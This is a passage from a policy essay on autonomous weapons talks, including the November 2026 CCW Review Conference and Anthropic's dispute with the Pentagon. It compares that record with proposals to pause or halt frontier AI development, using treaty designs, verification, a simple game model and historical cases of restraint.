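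Software that suggests targets to people is already used much more than autonomous weapons, and the two are often confused. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

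Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved and carried out the strikes. If the officers' account is accurate, though, human approval had become cursory. Heyns had worried about this when he wrote of supervisors with neither the time nor the information to use a veto. A treaty on weapons that select their own targets would not cover such software.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, did something closer to what Heyns had asked of governments. It already supplied the Pentagon, but its terms ruled out using the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

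Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. But he objected that the most capable AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, and said that it had not accepted.

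The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. Officials said that they had no intention of using the models in the ways Anthropic feared, that existing law and policy already governed such uses, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument has some merit, because elected governments are accountable for wars in a way that software companies are not. But a company is ordinarily free to decide what it sells and on what terms. American policy also permits autonomous weapons after review, so limiting the military to lawful uses would have done little to keep the models out of such weapons.

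President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Neither court had to decide whether AI should control weapons.

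Anthropic's refusal was a conditional halt by a supplier. It would end when the company itself judged its models reliable enough, and research could continue in the meantime, as under Heyns's proposal. No other party had to agree, so the halt could start at once but covered little. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, on terms that it said also kept its models from directing autonomous weapons. An attack drone that recognises vehicles can run on a small vision model, which an arms maker can get from many places, so the refusal mattered most for weapons that would need a general-purpose model. It also showed the consequences a supplier may face for holding to such a condition.

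### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's members had to choose a new one at their Review Conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16 to 20 November. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate that provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of holding another round of discussion.

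The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued in its working paper of 4 November that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

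*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. The conference never adopted an agenda or its rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞. A clear majority still backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028.

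By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework treaty. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without that presumption.

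At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed states to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation had said he lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

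The version of the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as adopted does not use the word "negotiate" for the group's task, 日本時事新聞 found. The group must draft an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to the weapons and how states should implement it. It must also consider whether that law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, first on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the CCW's members in November 2027, and the group will report in 2028.

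### Progress or failure?

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the result could also be seen as falling short.

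The comparison with the previous mandate partly supports them. The experts had been collecting elements for a possible instrument, and now they have to write it. They must also state its legal status, which earlier mandates left open. The United States got the ten days a year it wanted, but not its five-year schedule or a commitment to a non-binding text.

Campaigners compared the result with what most states had asked for. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but saw a strong signal in the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favor of negotiations.

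The campaigners have the stronger argument on the central point. The recommendation on a binding protocol needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 as easily as either could block negotiations in 2026. The two years of drafting could still be useful, because a finished text would be easier to take to another forum than a list of elements.

Some campaigners did not want to wait for that. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), subtitled "Enough is enough", urges supporters to take the issue elsewhere. Russia and North Korea had voted against the October resolution and China had abstained. 日本時事新聞 gave this as a reason for Japan to hesitate, since a treaty without them would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

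## What the record means for calls to pause advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

### Shared campaigners, different precedents

The Future of Life Institute, which wants negotiations on autonomous weapons moved out of the CCW, also organised the best-known calls to pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Stuart Russell and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, have been active in both causes. The institute hosted the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for treaty negotiations.

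The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell and another prominent AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who had both signed the weapons letter.

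In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000. Because the prohibition has conditions for lifting it, it is a moratorium, as Heyns's was, although one signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this "global ban" with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The statement also leaves open who decides when the conditions are met.

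Despite this overlap, pause advocates' main documents don't cite the weapons campaign as a model or a warning. When asked for a precedent in 2023, the Future of Life Institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some genetic engineering experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. It mentioned its work on autonomous weapons only to show that it also cared about present harms. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, Akhil (2023) gave two other precedents, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which atomic scientists urged restraint with the bomb in 1945.

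Later advocates mostly looked to treaties with inspectors. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the CCW among its precedents but not the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) chose protest movements on issues such as nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops and geoengineering as comparable to the one against AI.

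These advocates therefore do not make the comparison with Heyns's moratorium. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher who opposes a pause, came closer to using the weapons as a warning. He observed in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the war in Ukraine faster than any treaty could regulate them.

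### Three designs for a pause

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2026 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

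| | Heyns, 2013 | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Every state, separately | All AI labs, or governments if the labs do not | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What stops | Testing, production, transfer, use and related steps, but not research | Training of more powerful models | Large-scale training, and research that advances towards superintelligence |
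| Threshold | The weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention | "More powerful than GPT-4" | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ |
| End condition | An agreed international framework, with no date | At least six months | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Means of checking | Openness about weapons reviews, but no inspection | "Public and verifiable", with no method | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, intelligence |
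| Result by late 2026 | No state appears to have declared a moratorium | No leading lab paused on these terms | No government has adopted it |

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter within six months. The Future of Life Institute (2023) noted that in that time the EU had strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings. The letter may have contributed, but the EU was already writing its law. The labs went on to train more powerful models, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI. Scher and colleagues report that he has suggested he joined the race because it would happen without him. They concede that there is "not yet political will" for the agreement they propose, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

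The agreement's end condition is more demanding than Heyns's. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible tests, including years of success at making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and expect that the halt could last decades. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer to examine how such a halt might end. He found that none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and that they mainly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

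Finke points out that companies wanting to resume would work to satisfy the wording of any such test, whether or not the danger had passed, while others might try to prolong the halt after AI had become safe. An unambiguous test is easier to verify but measures the danger less well. He recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. This would avoid the open-ended commitment in Heyns's proposal, although developers could spend the pause preparing to race when it ends.

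### Would frontier AI be easier to pause?

CCW members argued for years over what makes a weapon autonomous. A limit on computing power is easier to state, since anyone with access to the records can count operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it to tests for dangerous abilities, because a test can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and their proposed agreement requires no approval below that level.

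They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. This brings back the problem of definition, because somebody has to decide which research to restrict. It also goes further than Heyns, who did not call for restrictions on research.

Frontier AI is easier to check than autonomous weapons in one important respect. A drone's autonomy may depend on a software setting and can run on a small model, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues propose that any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, be kept in a monitored facility.

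Amir doubts that this would work because nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, but inspectors would visit the data centre instead. He also notes that American export controls did not stop the Chinese company SMIC from making advanced chips for Huawei. One rival imposed those controls on another, so they are a poor guide to limits that both accept. The harder problem is telling forbidden training from the ordinary use of a model. Tamper-resistant chips that could do this are still in development, so the United States and China would at first have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

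States have rarely agreed to independent verification in recent decades. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These counts are weak evidence of what inspectors could technically do, but they suggest that verification depends on unusual political conditions.

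An army that gives up an autonomous weapon loses a military option, while a country that halts frontier AI training also gives up possible civilian advances in medicine and other fields. Both the 2023 letter and the treaty proposal limit this loss by leaving existing systems in use. Harrison offers some evidence that a commercially valuable technology can still be paused. He credits protests with helping to bring about Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. He spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests himself, so his estimates of the protesters' influence are rough.

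Finally, companies build frontier AI, and governments can give companies orders, whereas no comparable authority stands above a defence ministry. According to Amir, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Amir stresses that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order, but the episode also shows that a government can stop a leading developer at short notice. This advantage shrinks if governments come to see their AI companies as strategic assets. Kritski and Almeida (2026) write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would benefit the other.

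### Technologies without a substitute

Robert Trager's reply to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology suggests why that worry could be decisive. He argued that major powers generally do not give up militarily important technologies unless they have a substitute. Nuclear weapons were the substitute for biological ones, so a large Soviet programme that violated the biological weapons treaty did not greatly endanger the other members. He thought inspection would not easily solve the problem, because major powers have trusted it only where missing a violation would matter relatively little.

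Trager wrote about weapons, but his argument is more troubling for frontier AI. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and a secret project could matter enormously if it succeeded. The treaty proposal therefore depends on inspection in the circumstances where he expects states not to rely on it.

Finke gives a partial counterexample. Fear of nuclear war led states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that they might otherwise have considered too intrusive. But those inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. This is closer to what Trager recommended for autonomous weapons, which was non-proliferation first and norms against their use later. Trager acknowledged that the major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that gave up a means of defence, and that the approach might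 still fail.

Non-proliferation suits frontier AI less well. It could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states, but it would let the leading developers continue, so it would do little to reduce the risk that their models escape human control. Scher and colleagues therefore treat export controls as a supplement to a halt by those developers.

### An illustration with two rivals

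A simple game with invented numbers shows what would have to change for two rivals to pause. Each side decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a technology or pause. A side that builds alone gets 3, and one that pauses alone gets 0. Each side gets 2 if both pause and 1 if both build. In the last two columns, each side also loses 1.5 whenever either one builds.

| One side's choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds | Rival pauses, with shared loss | Rival builds, with shared loss |
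|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Build | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without the shared loss, each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. So both build and get 1 each, though each would have got 2 if both had paused.

With the shared loss, a side that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too (2 rather than 1.5), so mutual pausing is now stable. But a side that expects its rival to build still does better by building (−0.5 rather than −1.5), so mutual building is stable as well. Two governments could agree that pausing is best and still both build because neither trusts the other to pause.

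The larger the shared loss, the less governments need to trust each other to pause. If *L* is the loss and *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 2*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 2*p* + 1 − *L*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/*L*. With a loss of 1.5, a government has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause. With a loss of 4, it has to be more than one-quarter sure, and with a loss of 1 or less, pausing is never better.

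Governments act on the loss they expect, so belief in the danger must therefore come before verification. If only one government takes the danger seriously, the other builds regardless, which gives the first reason to build too. Once both believe in the danger, verification matters because it raises each side's confidence in the other. In this game, a large enough danger makes pausing worthwhile despite considerable suspicion, so Amir's claim that a pause fails the moment one party suspects the other of cheating is too strong.

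Autonomous weapons probably resemble the first version of the game more than the second, because they mostly kill people on the other side. If so, the failure of the Geneva talks is decent evidence about technologies that governments see mainly as an advantage, but weaker evidence about one they believe could destroy them too. For now, governments seem to see frontier AI mainly as an advantage. Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

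Unlike the players in this game, real rivals choose repeatedly, can respond when they catch each other cheating, and can slow down without stopping. In the game, the loss is also the same whether one side builds or both do. If a second builder added more than 1 to the danger, pausing would be the better choice even against a rival who was building. The game also has only two players, while more than two could build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

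Amir thinks some restraints require no trust. He proposes requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force, and argues that this rule would benefit every army whatever its enemies do, because a military whose systems escalate on their own endangers itself. The record gives little support for this argument. Armies want to control their weapons, but they also want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the signal, and in November 2026 Russia and the United States still resisted binding rules.

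### Do failed early rules still help?

At the Hague conference of 1899, states agreed to a five-year moratorium on a new way of fighting, dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Balloons were inaccurate, and the delegates expected a better, steerable kind to arrive soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had each made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify the original, now supported an extension because it feared air power would threaten its naval supremacy. Few major powers accepted the renewal. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

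The early rules on air attack arguably had lasting value, even though they appear to have failed. In 1907 states extended the existing prohibition on bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", which covered the air. Governments never adopted the fuller rules that jurists drafted in 1923, but the League of Nations invoked them against the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963. In 1977 states agreed on treaty rules for attacks from the air. On this view, a rule that fails at first still gives later negotiators something to build on, and the Geneva experts' description of an autonomous weapon may do the same.

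The benefit took decades, however, and bombing destroyed many cities first. Survivors of a war can write better rules for the next one, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, there may be no second chance to write rules. An early rule that fails to stop its development would then do little good. The argument works better for harms that societies can recover from, such as unemployment or some kinds of misuse.

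A less charitable view is that long talks mainly give governments cover while they develop the technology, and the weapons talks offer some evidence for this. Britain and the United States told the Human Rights Council that the subject belonged in disarmament forums, then opposed binding rules in the forum that took it up. Drones with more autonomy appeared while the talks went on. But there is no evidence that governments would have developed them more slowly without the talks, and the war in Ukraine gave them a much stronger reason to hurry. The talks probably did more to delay other diplomatic action than to speed up the weapons.

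Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states bypass the veto, as they did for cluster munitions in 2007. Those states fixed their goal in advance, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting. The resulting treaty gained 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China. For weapons, such a treaty can at least stigmatize their use. A treaty without the United States and China would do much less for frontier AI, because those countries do most of the building. The companion treaty to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would instead let its members order an inspection by majority vote of a 15-seat council. No single state could block an inspection, but the major powers would first have to agree to join on those terms.

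### Technologies that states left unbuilt

The weapons campaign may also make restraint look rarer than it is. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases of technologies that governments delayed or abandoned. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological "death dust". Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and overlook the ones that were never built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

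Several of these cases fit Trager's argument, since countries with nuclear bombs had little need for radiological dust. Sweden is harder to explain that way. It was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up the programme in 1968. Harrison attributes the decision to cost, public opposition and doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter anyone. Sweden's decision shows that a government can judge a powerful weapon not worth having, even with a nuclear-armed rival nearby.

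Maas did not expect the same of AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, made no money during development and belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it. He found these features weak or absent in AI, which makes money at every stage and has many developers. He suggested that governments might do better with indirect measures, such as steering investment towards different kinds of computer hardware, than with a treaty alone.
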